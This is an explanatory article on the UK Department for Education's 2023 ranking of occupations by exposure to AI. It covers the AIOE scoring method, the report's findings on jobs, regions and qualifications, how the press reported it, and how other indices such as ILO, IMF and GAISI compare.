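# The UK Department for Education's 2023 analysis of which jobs are most exposed to AI

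## What the report set out to measure and how it scored each occupation

*The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* ranks occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The Unit for Future Skills, a team in the UK Department for Education (DfE), wrote the report. The department published it on the government's website on 28 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The unit did the analysis because the education system and employers would have to adapt if workers were to have the skills to benefit from AI. It therefore also identified which qualifications lead to the highest-ranked occupations. The unit described the work as one of the first attempts to quantify AI's impact on the UK job market separately from automation in general.

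The results are all relative. They show that accountants are more exposed to AI than roofers, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, or by when. The report quotes an estimate from earlier research that 10 to 30 per cent of UK jobs are highly automatable, but says in the same footnote that the net effect on employment is unclear. It also asks readers to treat the position of any one occupation with caution, since both AI and the data will change. Its only forecast is that the broad themes of the ranking will continue.

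The Department for Education ranked occupations by exposure, meaning the overlap between a job and the capabilities of AI. It took the idea and the method from three US academics. Felten, Raj and Seamans devised the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021) and took no position on whether AI would replace workers or help them. An occupation's score is the same in either case. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), they give the example of a telemarketer. A language model might listen to a customer's replies and feed the telemarketer suitable prompts, or a bot might make the call without a telemarketer.

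The DfE's wording slightly blurs the distinction between exposure and job loss. The report's title uses the word "impact", and its summary refers to "highly impacted jobs". But the DfE stated in the summary, and again beside the main results, that it had not separated jobs that AI would aid from jobs that it would replace. It described an International Monetary Fund adjustment for complementarity (how far the setting of a job makes AI likely to assist the worker rather than replace them) but did not apply it to the ranking. Some earlier evidence supported treating exposure and job loss separately. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), a forerunner of the AIOE, linked advances in AI to US occupations and found that the affected ones had, on average, a small rise in wages and no change in employment, though that result concerns the AI of the 2010s.

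### From ten AI applications to a score for each job

The calculation starts from ten things that AI systems can do:

- play abstract strategy games, such as chess and go
- play real-time video games
- recognise objects in images
- answer questions about images
- generate images
- answer simple questions about a text (reading comprehension)
- model, predict or mimic human language (language modelling)
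- translate
- turn speech into text
- recognise instrumental music tracks

Felten and colleagues took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation that tracked progress in AI, and kept the fields in which it had recorded progress from 2010 onwards. Some of these, such as video games and music recognition, seem to have little to do with office work. The three researchers did not present the list as complete, but after talking to experts in the field they believed it covered the most likely and most common uses of AI.

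The next input is O\*NET, the US government's database of the abilities and activities that each occupation requires. It describes every occupation by the same 52 abilities, which are cognitive (such as deductive reasoning), sensory, physical (such as stamina) or psychomotor (such as arm-hand steadiness). Felten and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each AI application was related to each ability. The workers answered yes or no, according to *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the O\*NET programme. Each pairing of an application with an ability has a score between 0 and 1, which is presumably something like the share of workers who said the two were related.

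Adding up the ten scores for an ability gives that ability's exposure:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

Here *i* stands for one of the ten applications, *j* for one of the 52 abilities, *x*<sub>ij</sub> for the relatedness of that application to that ability, and *A*<sub>j</sub> for the ability's exposure. (The published versions print *A*<sub>ij</sub>, but summing over *i* leaves *j* as the only index.) Every application counts equally, so an ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to all ten would have an exposure of 5. The DfE then put its ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

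The score for an occupation is an average of these exposures, in which the abilities that matter most to the job count for most:

$$AIOE_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk} A_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk}}, \qquad w_{jk} = L_{jk} I_{jk}$$

The letter *k* stands for the occupation and *w*<sub>jk</sub> for the weight of ability *j* in it. The weight is the product of *L*<sub>jk</sub>, the level of the ability that the occupation requires (the papers also call this "prevalence"), and *I*<sub>jk</sub>, the importance of the ability to the occupation. Both ratings come from O\*NET, where importance goes up to 5 and level up to 7. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88. Static strength has an importance of 1 and a level of 0, so it has no effect on their average. Felten and colleagues divide each rating by its maximum to put the two on the same scale, though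 the division cancels out in the ratio.

The denominator of the fraction stops an occupation from scoring highly just because it needs many abilities. In the US data, surgeons had the third-highest total before the division and physicists the fourth. After it, physicists ranked 61st, still well above average. Surgeons fell to 387th, slightly below average, because much of their work depends on physical and psychomotor abilities with little exposure to AI.

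This small example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose that jobs needed only two abilities, reading (exposure 0.8) and stamina (exposure 0.2). The weights below are level multiplied by importance.

| Occupation | Weight on reading | Weight on stamina | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 2 | (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2) / 22 = 16.4 / 22 = 0.75 |
| Roofer | 4 | 16 | (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16) / 20 = 6.4 / 20 = 0.32 |

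The last step is to standardise each occupation's raw figure by subtracting the mean across all occupations and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. If the mean were 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.15, the accountant would score (0.75 − 0.55) / 0.15, or about 1.3, and the roofer (0.32 − 0.55) / 0.15, or about −1.5. The roofer's negative score means that its exposure is below average, not that it has none, since its raw figure was 0.32. Standardising also removes information about the overall level of exposure. If the exposure of every ability doubled, the mean and standard deviation would double too, and every occupation's score would stay the same.

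### Moving the score to the UK

All of this describes American jobs, so the DfE matched O\*NET's occupations to those in SOC 2010, the UK's 2010 Standard Occupational Classification, to get British scores. The four-digit SOC 2010 codes define the occupations in the ranking. The unit used SOC 2010 rather than the newer SOC 2020 because its data on training used the older classification and because official surveys had assigned some people the wrong SOC 2020 codes. It expected that switching would change the order slightly but not the overall findings.

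The DfE scored each industry and region by averaging the scores of the occupations within it, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. The employment figures came from the Annual Population Survey, which records people where they live. Someone who lives in Kent and commutes to an office in London therefore counts towards the South East's score, not London's.

The DfE also published a separate score for large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. This takes only one change to the method, which Felten and colleagues made in 2023. They gave each application a weight, α<sub>i</sub>, so that the first formula becomes

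$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i x_{ij}$$

and set the weight to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine. The survey answers stayed as they were. They date from before ChatGPT, so no rater had a modern chatbot in mind when judging what language modelling had to do with, say, written expression. Across US occupations the LLM score and the original score have a correlation of 0.979, where 1 would be a perfect match.

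To score qualifications, the unit linked them to jobs using ASHE-LEO, a dataset that joins education records to an official survey of hours and earnings and covers about 100,000 people for each year. The unit selected employees aged 23 to 30 in the 2018–19 tax year and gave each qualification the average score of the jobs its holders were doing. It noted that those jobs may have had little to do with the training. The data also predate the pandemic, and most of the apprenticeships were under schemes that existed before an overhaul that began in 2017.

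### How well the score stands up

Nobody can observe exposure directly, so a score for it needs evidence that it measures exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) makes this point against exposure indices in general. Felten and colleagues conceded in 2021 that they had no clear benchmark for testing their index, and ran four checks instead. These checks answer some of the objections better than others.

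The whole score depends on answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who are lay people. Felten and colleagues repeated the calculation using only respondents with graduate degrees, or degrees in computer science or engineering, and got a consistent set of links. This reasonably answers the worry about ignorant or careless raters, but it cannot rule out a mistake that educated and uneducated people share. Putka and colleagues argue that averaging over many raters removes individual quirks but not systematic gaps in knowledge. They mainly object that people who understand a job seldom understand AI, and vice versa. This objection has less force here than against surveys that ask about whole jobs, since the workers didn't need to know what an actuary does. They did have to judge how far image recognition bears on inductive reasoning, though it is not obvious that anyone knows this.

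The Department for Education used American job descriptions because, as it noted, the UK had no equivalent of O\*NET. It therefore gave a British solicitor or nurse the abilities of the nearest American counterpart, and did not report a test of how much this matters. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) allows a later check. It presents the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI), which uses language models to rate the tasks British workers say they do. The index has a rank correlation of 0.80 with the AIOE score and 0.75 with the LLM score. The American data therefore cannot have badly distorted the overall ranking, although with correlations of that size quite a few individual occupations could still be misplaced. This check is worth more than agreement with most other measures, because 16 of the 19 core studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed drew on O\*NET. Measures that share a source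 do not confirm one another independently, as the discussion of limitations in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes clear.

The UK has had its own database since 30 April 2026, when Skills England, a public body that has moved from the DfE to the Department for Work and Pensions, released *The UK Standard Skills Classification* (2026). It covers 3,350 occupational skills and 22,583 tasks, and estimates how much each skill matters in the UK occupations that use it. Redoing the 2023 ranking with it would mean changing the method as well as the data, because it describes skills and tasks and has no counterpart to most of the 52 abilities. The classification also still draws partly on American data. *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report* (Bachelor, Cardenas Rubio, Day and colleagues, 2026) lists O\*NET among its sources, alongside UK job adverts and material from the body that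 then ran apprenticeship standards.

The deeper weakness is probably that the score is based on abilities rather than tasks. People use the ability to understand written text both to check an invoice and to settle a point of law, and AI may be ready for one but not the other. The 2021 paper compares surgeons with slaughterhouse workers. Both need steady, dexterous hands, but surgeons are in the 52nd percentile of exposure and slaughterers in the 2nd, because surgeons also need to reason and solve problems. That seems sensible, but the paper's comparison of accountants with mathematical technicians is more troubling. Cognitive abilities make up about 80 per cent of the ability total for both, yet accountants are in the 99th percentile and technicians in the 68th. The gap comes from the remaining fifth, which for accountants is almost wholly sensory abilities, such as sight and hearing, while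 for technicians nearly half of it is physical or psychomotor. Felten and colleagues defend the result on the ground that AI is good at perception and pattern recognition, but it is hard to believe that an accountant's use of eyes and ears is such a strong guide to what AI will do to accountancy.

Putka and colleagues add that doing a job well may take more than doing each task well, because tasks depend on one another. An average over abilities or tasks doesn't capture this.

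The original formula gives every AI application equal weight, but this matters less than one might fear. Skill at video games counts as much as language modelling, and two applications that involve interpreting images count separately although they overlap. Felten and colleagues wanted to avoid arbitrary weights, and found that scores changed little when they used other sets of applications. They also assumed that no application makes another more useful, which they accepted as a limitation. The most striking evidence that the scores are stable is the correlation of 0.979 after nine of the ten applications were removed. A less favourable reading is that the scores are stable partly because they contain so little information about the applications. Raters linked nearly every application to cognitive abilities first and sensory ones next, so almost any list would have put desk jobs at the top.

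The score does not measure how good AI is. The first version of the method, from 2018, included a term for progress, based on how far each application had advanced between 2010 and 2015. The researchers dropped it in 2021 to make the method forward-looking, and since then an application has counted the same however well it works. The score has no term for adoption either, so it ignores cost, regulation and customers' wishes. The closest the method comes to addressing these gaps is a check against US job adverts, which found a strong positive correlation between the score and demand for AI skills in an occupation. This is encouraging, though an advert that mentions AI skills may be for someone who builds AI systems rather than someone whose work AI could do.

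Leaving adoption out is defensible if the aim is to measure potential. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes what workers could do with AI from what they are doing with it, and warns that records of use understate AI's abilities wherever organisations are slow to take it up. Most such records also come from chat applications and miss other kinds of AI. But a measure of potential cannot by itself support a forecast about jobs, and the DfE did forecast that its themes would last, citing the robustness tests in the 2021 paper. One of those tests is relevant to the future. It found that scores stayed fairly stable over the short to medium term when O\*NET revised its job descriptions, but it kept AI's links to human abilities fixed. Felten and colleagues had deliberately left robotics out because they thought AI was largely software and would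 have little influence on physical work. The low scores of roofers and plasterers depend on that remaining true.

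## What the report found and how it was received

Management consultants and business analysts came first in the DfE's main ranking, followed by financial managers, accountants and psychologists. Sports players came last, one place below roofers. The table lists the ten highest and ten lowest occupations for all AI and for LLMs alone, and replaces the official "not elsewhere classified" with "other".

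| Place from top or bottom | Most exposed, all AI | Most exposed, LLMs | Least exposed, all AI | Least exposed, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Management consultants and business analysts | Telephone salespersons | Sports players | Fork-lift truck drivers |
| 2 | Financial managers and directors | Solicitors | Roofers, roof tilers and slaters | Roofers, roof tilers and slaters |
| 3 | Chartered and certified accountants | Psychologists | Elementary construction occupations | Steel erectors |
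| 4 | Psychologists | Further education teachers | Plasterers | Vehicle valeters and cleaners |
| 5 | Purchasing managers and directors | Market and street traders and assistants | Steel erectors | Elementary construction occupations |
| 6 | Actuaries, economists and statisticians | Other legal professionals | Vehicle valeters and cleaners | Plasterers |
| 7 | Business and financial project managers | Credit controllers | Hospital porters | Metal plate workers and riveters |
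| 8 | Finance and investment analysts and advisers | Human resources administrators | Cleaners and domestics | Vehicle paint technicians |
| 9 | Other legal professionals | Public relations professionals | Floorers and wall tilers | Floorers and wall tilers |
| 10 | Other business associate professionals | Management consultants and business analysts | Metal plate workers and riveters | Other mobile machine drivers and operatives |

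The two rankings put similar kinds of work at the top, but only eight occupations appear in the top twenty of both. Solicitors rank twelfth for exposure to all AI and second for exposure to LLMs, while telephone salespersons rank first for LLMs but are outside the top twenty for all AI. The two scores are very highly correlated in the US data, but a correlation across hundreds of occupations still allows large differences in order among the few at the top. These differences are a good reason not to put much weight on whether a job ranked third or thirteenth.

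Four of the twenty jobs most exposed to LLMs are in education, compared with one of the twenty most exposed to AI in general. The Department for Education linked this to public statements about teachers using tools like ChatGPT to prepare material, which would be an example of AI helping workers.

Some entries on the LLM list look odd, though a high rank does not mean that ChatGPT could do the job. Market and street traders came fifth and clergy thirteenth, ahead of university teachers. Like telephone salespersons, they presumably rank high because they talk a lot in their work, since the LLM score gives most weight to abilities that survey respondents linked to language. The American job descriptions may also have contributed, as the US classification puts street vendors in the same occupation as door-to-door salespeople.

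The DfE said roofers and plasterers scored low because their work is technically difficult, takes place in unpredictable surroundings and is too poorly paid to be worth automating. It made an exception for sports players. The formula does not include wages or costs, so this reasoning does not explain the low scores, though it may well be true. It closely resembles a passage about gardeners and plumbers in the Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, a 2018 review of research on automation in general.

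The DfE's explanations of the exceptions have the same problem. Occupations that normally require a degree scored highest as a group, but vets, medical radiographers, dentists, physiotherapists and senior police officers ranked only around the middle overall. The DfE suggested that radiographers might score lower than expected because they already use AI. The score does not include current use, so a more likely reason is that radiographers spend much of their day moving patients and equipment. Security guards were the exception among the least skilled jobs, with a comparatively high score. The DfE mentioned AI that monitors live video and robots that patrol buildings, but these are also facts about the security market, not about the 52 abilities.

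### Industries and regions

Finance and insurance was the most exposed industry, because it employs many people in finance and clerical roles. Five others scored highly: information and communication; professional, scientific and technical services; property; public administration and defence; and education. The least exposed were accommodation and food, the motor trades, agriculture, transport and storage, and construction. The LLM scores produced the same top six and bottom five, with education a little higher.

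Exposure to AI can vary widely within an industry. Professional, scientific and technical services scored 0.86, where zero is the average occupation, but veterinary activities, which are part of that industry, scored −0.06.

Only London and the South East had above-average exposure to AI among the UK's regions and nations, and the North East had the lowest. London has a larger share of programmers, financial managers and IT professionals than the North East, and a smaller share of people in skilled trades, caring and elementary jobs. But the regional gaps were much smaller than those between occupations or industries, since every region needs teachers, nurses and cleaners. In any one region, 55 to 80 per cent of occupations made up about the same share of the workforce as they did across the UK. The DfE expected larger differences between smaller areas, where job markets vary more.

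City AM's *The City set to be hit hardest by AI* (2023) reported that the City of London was five times more exposed than the North East. The DfE's regional analysis covered London as a whole, not the City, and counted workers by where they lived. The multiple is also meaningless, because zero on this scale means average exposure rather than none. If one region scored 0.25 and another 0.05, the first score would be five times the second. Adding 1 to every score would not change which region was more exposed, but the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

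### Training

The training results follow from the occupational ones, since each qualification's score was the average score of its holders' jobs. Level 3 is equivalent to A-levels and level 6 to a bachelor's degree.

| Qualification | Route | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance, level 4/5 | Apprenticeship | 1.31 |
| Economics, level 7 and above | Higher education | 1.26 |
| Accounting and finance, level 4/5 | Further education | 1.22 |
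| Mathematics and statistics, level 7 and above | Higher education | 1.15 |
| Building and construction, level 4/5 | Further education | 0.51 |
| Animal care and veterinary science, level 6 | Higher education | −0.03 |
| Building and construction, level 2 | Further education | −0.74 |
| Building and construction, level 2 | Apprenticeship | −0.92 |

The level of a qualification could matter as much as its subject. People with a level 4 or 5 further education qualification in building had well above average exposure to AI, presumably because many went on to plan or manage building work rather than lay bricks. In higher education, even the lowest-scoring subject the DfE listed had almost exactly average exposure.

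Women in the sample scored 0.34 and men 0.06. The DfE did not explain the gap, but the subjects with the lowest scores were building, manufacturing and transport, whose students are mostly men. The figures cover only employees aged 23 to 30, so they do not show the gap in the whole workforce.

Apprenticeships at level 4 and above led to jobs more exposed to AI than any other training route did, but the DfE warned that few people in its data had taken one. Most of those who had were trained under the schemes that existed before the 2017 overhaul, which were mainly in accounting, professional services and IT. The result therefore largely reflects those fields, and is a weaker guide to the jobs that people starting a higher apprenticeship now will enter.

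The DfE tried to make up for this with newer data. It took apprenticeship starts from 2022/23 and matched each apprenticeship to the occupations it prepares people for, using maps from the Institute for Apprenticeships and Technical Education, the body then in charge of apprenticeship standards. Levels 4 and 5 were again highly exposed, more so than level 6. Two apprenticeships, for police constables and registered nurses, made up nearly 30 per cent of starts at level 6 and pulled its average down. Without them, the level 6 average rose to 0.81, much closer to level 4. This version solves the problem of age and size, but the maps show only where an apprenticeship is meant to lead, which may differ from where apprentices end up.

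### How the press reported it

Much of the early coverage was careful. Bloomberg's story, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management reprinted, said that consultants and City finance workers were among those most exposed to changes at work, and that the analysis did not separate good effects from bad. The story made one clear mistake, calling management consultants the occupation most exposed to "any" of the ten applications, when they ranked first for the ten combined but tenth for language modelling.

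The trade press for colleges had the most to say about training. FE Week's *Higher-level apprenticeships ‘most exposed’ training route to AI advancement* explained that the apprenticeship data mostly described the older schemes. It also included the DfE's caveat that exposure could mean AI either aiding or replacing workers. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors high on British AI-impact list* (2023) repeated the DfE's point that the analysis measured relative exposure to AI, not its absolute impact.

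Other outlets treated exposure as a risk of losing one's job. ITPro's *AI job risks* said skilled workers were the most likely to "lose out" and that Londoners had the highest exposure to "potential job losses", although the DfE had written only about exposure to AI. The Indian news agency IANS went further with its headline, *Business analysts, accountants, psychologists most likely to lose job due to AI* (2023). It also wrote that the DfE had examined systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but the department had not tested any AI systems.

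The Law Gazette also treated exposure as a measure of replacement, calling roofers and sports players the least likely to be replaced by AI. This is easier to justify for jobs with low exposure, because AI that can do little of a job can hardly replace the person who does it, whereas AI that can do much of a job might still leave that person employed and busier. Even so, the ranking shows only that roofers are less exposed than other workers, not that their jobs are safe. In *Solicitors make government list of jobs ‘most exposed’ to AI*, Duncan (2023) suggested, not very seriously, that solicitors retrain as roofers, plasterers or window cleaners.

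Optimists also read too much into the scores. Wadds' *Public relations braces for AI* (2023) took public relations' ninth place on the LLM list as a sign that AI has strong potential to help with writing and other everyday tasks. That is plausible, but the score would have been the same if AI were about to replace press officers. Wadds did mention that the DfE's assumptions were uncertain.

The DfE's own loose wording made these misreadings easier, though the outlets that looked for its caveat had no trouble finding it.

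Neither trade unions nor academics seem to have published a detailed response when the report came out. *Impact of AI on Jobs in the UK* (Ranger, 2023), an article for the technology site TechRepublic, quoted David Shrier of Imperial College Business School and James Hayton of the Institute for the Future of Work, but on AI and jobs in general rather than on the DfE's method. Both thought that junior staff were at greater risk than senior staff. Shrier thought firms would still need an experienced person to check what AI produced, but not the many juniors who used to do that work. The DfE's ranking can't test this, because it gives a trainee solicitor and a senior partner the same score if both are classed as solicitors.

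### Where "10 to 30 per cent" came from

The DfE quoted the best-known figure in the coverage, that 10 to 30 per cent of jobs are automatable with AI, as background; it was not a result of the department's own analysis. ITPro reported it as a finding of the research, and Ranger's article had the same range in its headline.

The analysis came out of a dispute among economists over how many jobs were at risk of automation. The Royal Society and British Academy traced the dispute to a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who judged whole occupations and put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, instead judged the tasks within each job and arrived at 10 per cent for the UK. The accountancy firm PwC refined the OECD method in *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) and estimated that up to 30 per cent of UK jobs could be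 at high risk by the early 2030s.

PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (2018) extended the work to 29 countries. It defined high risk as at least a 70 per cent probability of automation, and based its estimates mainly on technical feasibility. PwC thought that costs, law and regulation might hold automation back in practice, and that new jobs would broadly make up for those lost.

In the same year the Royal Society and British Academy wrote that a consensus had "begun to emerge" on 10 to 30 per cent of jobs. They cited the OECD study and PwC for the range over two decades, so the range had one estimate at each end, and the higher estimate was a reworking of the lower one. They called these jobs "highly automatable" in their summary, but in the body of the review they wrote that the jobs could be subject to "some level" of automation over the next two decades, which is a much weaker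 claim. They thought studies of this kind might be most useful for starting a discussion about which jobs were at risk.

Five years later the DfE combined the two versions in a single footnote and kept the phrase "over the next two decades", so a period that had run to about 2038 now seemed to run to 2043. The report's introduction gave no period, and the technology press put this shorter version at the top of its coverage. ITPro quoted the footnote, including its doubts about the net effect on employment, but only at the end of its article.

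The larger problem is that PwC's range covers automation of every kind, including robots and driverless vehicles, while the DfE ranked jobs by exposure to AI. PwC estimated that the risk was highest in transport and storage (56 per cent), manufacturing (46 per cent) and wholesale and retail (44 per cent). It put the risk at 46 per cent for people with GCSEs or less and about 12 per cent for graduates. The DfE's ranking is almost exactly the reverse, with graduates near the top and transport near the bottom.

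The two reports are partly compatible, since PwC expected AI to affect financial services before transport. But anyone who combines them, as ITPro did, is likely to conclude that up to 30 per cent of jobs are at risk and that these are the jobs of consultants and accountants, a result no study had found.

In 2026, City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* credited "government analysis" with an estimate that 10 to 30 per cent of jobs were automatable "using current AI technologies", with higher-skilled roles more likely to be affected. The pairing of these two claims suggests that the 2023 report was the source, directly or at second hand. The automation estimates were by then eight to ten years old, and they were forecasts of what machines might be able to do by the 2030s, not assessments of current AI.

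### Use in government and Parliament

The scores were most useful to people who wanted to apply them to a particular place. The North East Combined Authority's *Estimating the exposure of occupations to artificial intelligence* combined them with the number of people in each occupation in the region. It explained that a high score meant AI would change a job, but did not show whether AI would assist with the job or automate it. Because the DfE had used the older SOC 2010 occupation codes, local users, including the Combined Authority, had to rely on employment figures from 2021, the last that fitted those codes.

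Skills England cited the report for a different purpose. Its work on AI skills, which it described as building on the DfE's (Skills England, 2025), drew on six national workshops, a discussion with senior figures and desk research. It set out which AI skills people need at each level of seniority and gave employers a checklist for adopting the technology. This work is only loosely connected to the DfE's ranking. Construction was among the least exposed industries in 2023, yet Skills England found AI adoption accelerating in all ten sectors it studied, including construction, where firms were using it for drone surveys, planning and site safety. The two findings are compatible because a bricklayer's abilities may overlap very little with AI while the firm that employs the bricklayer still needs people who can use it.

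In Parliament, the report served mainly as evidence that the government had looked into the matter. In *Employment* (2025), an October 2025 answer to a question about guidance for businesses, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan cited the 2023 analysis and said the government was considering how to update it.

In January 2026, the UK government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit published *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which does not cite the DfE's report. By June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was referring Parliament to the unit's assessment when a member asked about automation and employment. For its main estimate of exposure, the assessment relied on International Monetary Fund figures, which use the same index by Felten and colleagues as the DfE's report. The unit warned that such indices "have not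 been extensively validated against real-world outcomes".

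## Whether other measures and surveys of AI use agree with the ranking

### The DfE's own cross-checks

The Department for Education compared its scores with two other studies. One was a July 2023 study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, of which American workers were more exposed to AI. Pew's researchers started from O\*NET's 41 work activities instead of its 52 abilities, and used their collective judgement to rate each activity's exposure as low, medium or high. The DfE applied these ratings to UK occupations. The quarter of occupations in which high-exposure activities mattered most were largely those with high AIOE scores. The match with the LLM scores was slightly weaker. A similar exercise with low-exposure activities picked out jobs near the bottom of the ranking.

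This comparison is a useful check on the Mechanical Turk survey, since a few researchers judging activities arrived at much the same order as a crowd of lay people judging abilities. It can't reveal errors in the job descriptions, because both methods used O\*NET's descriptions and both sets of scores were mapped from American jobs to British ones.

The other study came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It separated occupations that AI might mostly automate from those it might mostly assist. The DfE matched the ILO's "high automation" group to 16 UK occupations. Most are clerical or deal with customers, such as bank and post office clerks, pensions and insurance clerks, typists, call centre staff, travel agents and telephone salespersons. The list also includes authors and translators, librarians and brokers.

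The DfE said these 16 occupations tended to have the highest exposure scores. They do score highly, but few are at the very top. Only two, human resources administrators and bookkeepers, are among the twenty occupations most exposed to all AI, and none is in the top fourteen. Three are in the top twenty for exposure to LLMs. Management consultants, financial managers and accountants, who lead the main ranking, are not on the automation list. The ILO's longer list of jobs that AI would mostly assist includes jobs with a wide range of scores, but none with the very lowest.

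### Why the most exposed jobs need not be the most replaceable

Dwan-O'Reilly (2026) applied the ILO's 2025 index to the UK for the Greater London Authority in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*. To build the index, the ILO combined workers' and experts' judgements of how well generative AI could do particular tasks, then had two language models score the rest of a list of about 30,000 tasks. It graded each occupation by the average score of its tasks and by how much those scores varied.

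The variation matters because a job with a few tasks that AI can't do still needs someone to do them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payroll clerk and a consultant both have an average task score of 0.6. All the clerk's tasks score between 0.55 and 0.65, while half the consultant's score 0.9 and half 0.3. AI might eventually take over most of the clerk's job, while the consultant would more likely hand over the high-scoring tasks and spend longer on the others. The DfE's published ranking uses averages alone, so it would rank the two jobs equally.

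The ILO sorts exposed jobs into four levels and groups jobs with little exposure separately. Clerical workers, bookkeepers and brokers are at level 4, where exposure is high and even across tasks. Accountants, economists and software developers are at level 3. Management consultants, who rank first in the DfE's analysis, are only at level 2. Primary school teachers have limited exposure, although the DfE placed education among the six most exposed industries. Dwan-O'Reilly found that administrative and clerical staff make up almost 90 per cent of London's workers at level 4.

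The International Monetary Fund (IMF) approached the problem differently. It kept the AIOE score and adjusted it for complementarity, which it judged from the setting of the work: how much responsibility the job carries for other people, how critical its decisions are, and what happens if they are wrong. A solicitor and a legal secretary may both spend the day on documents, but the solicitor answers for the advice. The UK government cited these IMF shares of workers in January 2026:

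| | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

The UK has a larger share of exposed workers than the average advanced economy, but the whole difference comes from workers in high-complementarity jobs. Its share of workers with high exposure and low complementarity, whose tasks the IMF thought AI was more likely to take over, is no larger than average.

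The IMF built its measure on the AIOE score, so it is not an independent check on which jobs are exposed. It adjusts that score for complementarity, which rests partly on a judgement about where people will accept AI working unsupervised. Such attitudes could change faster than the abilities a job requires. Still, the IMF found that highly skilled occupations tended to have both high exposure and high complementarity, so the adjustment would probably have moved many professionals down the DfE's ranking relative to clerks.

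The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a UK think tank, emphasised back-office and entry-level work in March 2024, whereas the DfE had emphasised professionals. The two still overlap on back-office jobs, since bookkeepers, credit controllers and human resources administrators are all in the DfE's top twenty. The DfE's ranking is of little use for entry-level work because its occupational codes group junior and senior staff together. Dwan-O'Reilly points out that many exposed administrative and associate jobs are routes into the professions. If AI removed them, a profession could later run short of experienced people, even if AI never did the senior work.

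Whether an exposed job disappears also depends on how much of the work customers want. If AI makes an accountant's work cheaper and clients buy much more of it, firms may need as many accountants as before. Dwan-O'Reilly doesn't treat level 3 professionals as safe, because employers might meet unchanged demand with smaller teams.

### An index built from British workers' own accounts

GAISI, the index based on the tasks British workers say they do, is probably the best independent check on the DfE's ranking. Its data come from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate how important each of up to 44 tasks is to their job, from essential to not at all important. The tasks range from writing long documents to carrying heavy objects. In the 2023–24 survey, 5,784 workers gave full answers.

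For the 2026 version of *Nine Raters, One Index*, the researchers asked nine language models from three vendors to judge each task in each of 25 broad occupational groups, which makes 1,100 combinations. The models had to estimate the probability that generative AI would cut the time a task takes by at least a quarter, either on its own, or with additional software, or through its ability to handle images. The researchers gave full weight to the first probability and half weight to the other two. A worker's score is then

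$$G_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{44} I_{ki}\left[P^{(1)}_{ok} + 0.5\left(P^{(2)}_{ok} + P^{(3)}_{ok}\right)\right]}{\sum_{k=1}^{44} I_{ki}}$$

where *i* is the worker, *k* the task and *o* the worker's occupational group. *I*<sub>ki</sub> is the importance the worker gave the task, from 0 to 1, and the three *P*s are the probabilities in the order above. If a model gave a task probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the task would count for 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6. Like the AIOE score, this is a weighted average, but of tasks instead of abilities, and two people in the same occupation can have different scores.

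The generative AI index ranks jobs in an order close to the DfE's. It correlates better with the DfE's general score (0.80) than with its score for language models (0.75), which is a little odd, but the figures vary with the rater and their ranges overlap. Older measures give a very different order. The correlation with Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation risk is −0.58, so the jobs their study rated most at risk from computers are mostly not the ones exposed to generative AI.

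In GAISI, higher managers, professionals and technicians are on average at the 69th percentile of exposure, and operatives and elementary workers are at the 14th. Graduates are 25 points above people whose highest qualification is at secondary level. Both results fit the DfE's findings. However, the DfE gave young women a clearly higher average score than young men, whereas women and men in the workforce as a whole are level in GAISI. The difference in ages or in method may explain this.

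The researchers' main finding is that nine models, given the same tasks and instructions, rated the tasks in largely the same order but at different levels. Correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5, a natural line for "highly exposed", was under 0.1 per cent with one model and 38 per cent with another. The definition of exposure matters as much. When the researchers instructed one model to count only time savings of at least half, instead of at least a quarter, the share of jobs above the line fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while the order barely changed.

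A ranking such as the DfE's is therefore much more robust than any count of exposed jobs. This is truer of broad groups of occupations than of an individual occupation's exact position. Media professionals, for example, ranked anywhere from first to fifteenth out of 78 occupations, depending on the model.

Agreement among the nine models is also weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters would be, because the models were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI will affect. If those articles are wrong, averaging the models won't correct the mistake. The correlation with an American index of exposure to generative AI is reassuring, because it is almost the same whether human raters or a language model supplied that index's scores. But the 44 tasks account for only about a third of working hours, and the index built from them assumes that the rest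 of a job resembles the part they cover.

### London and the trouble with headline counts

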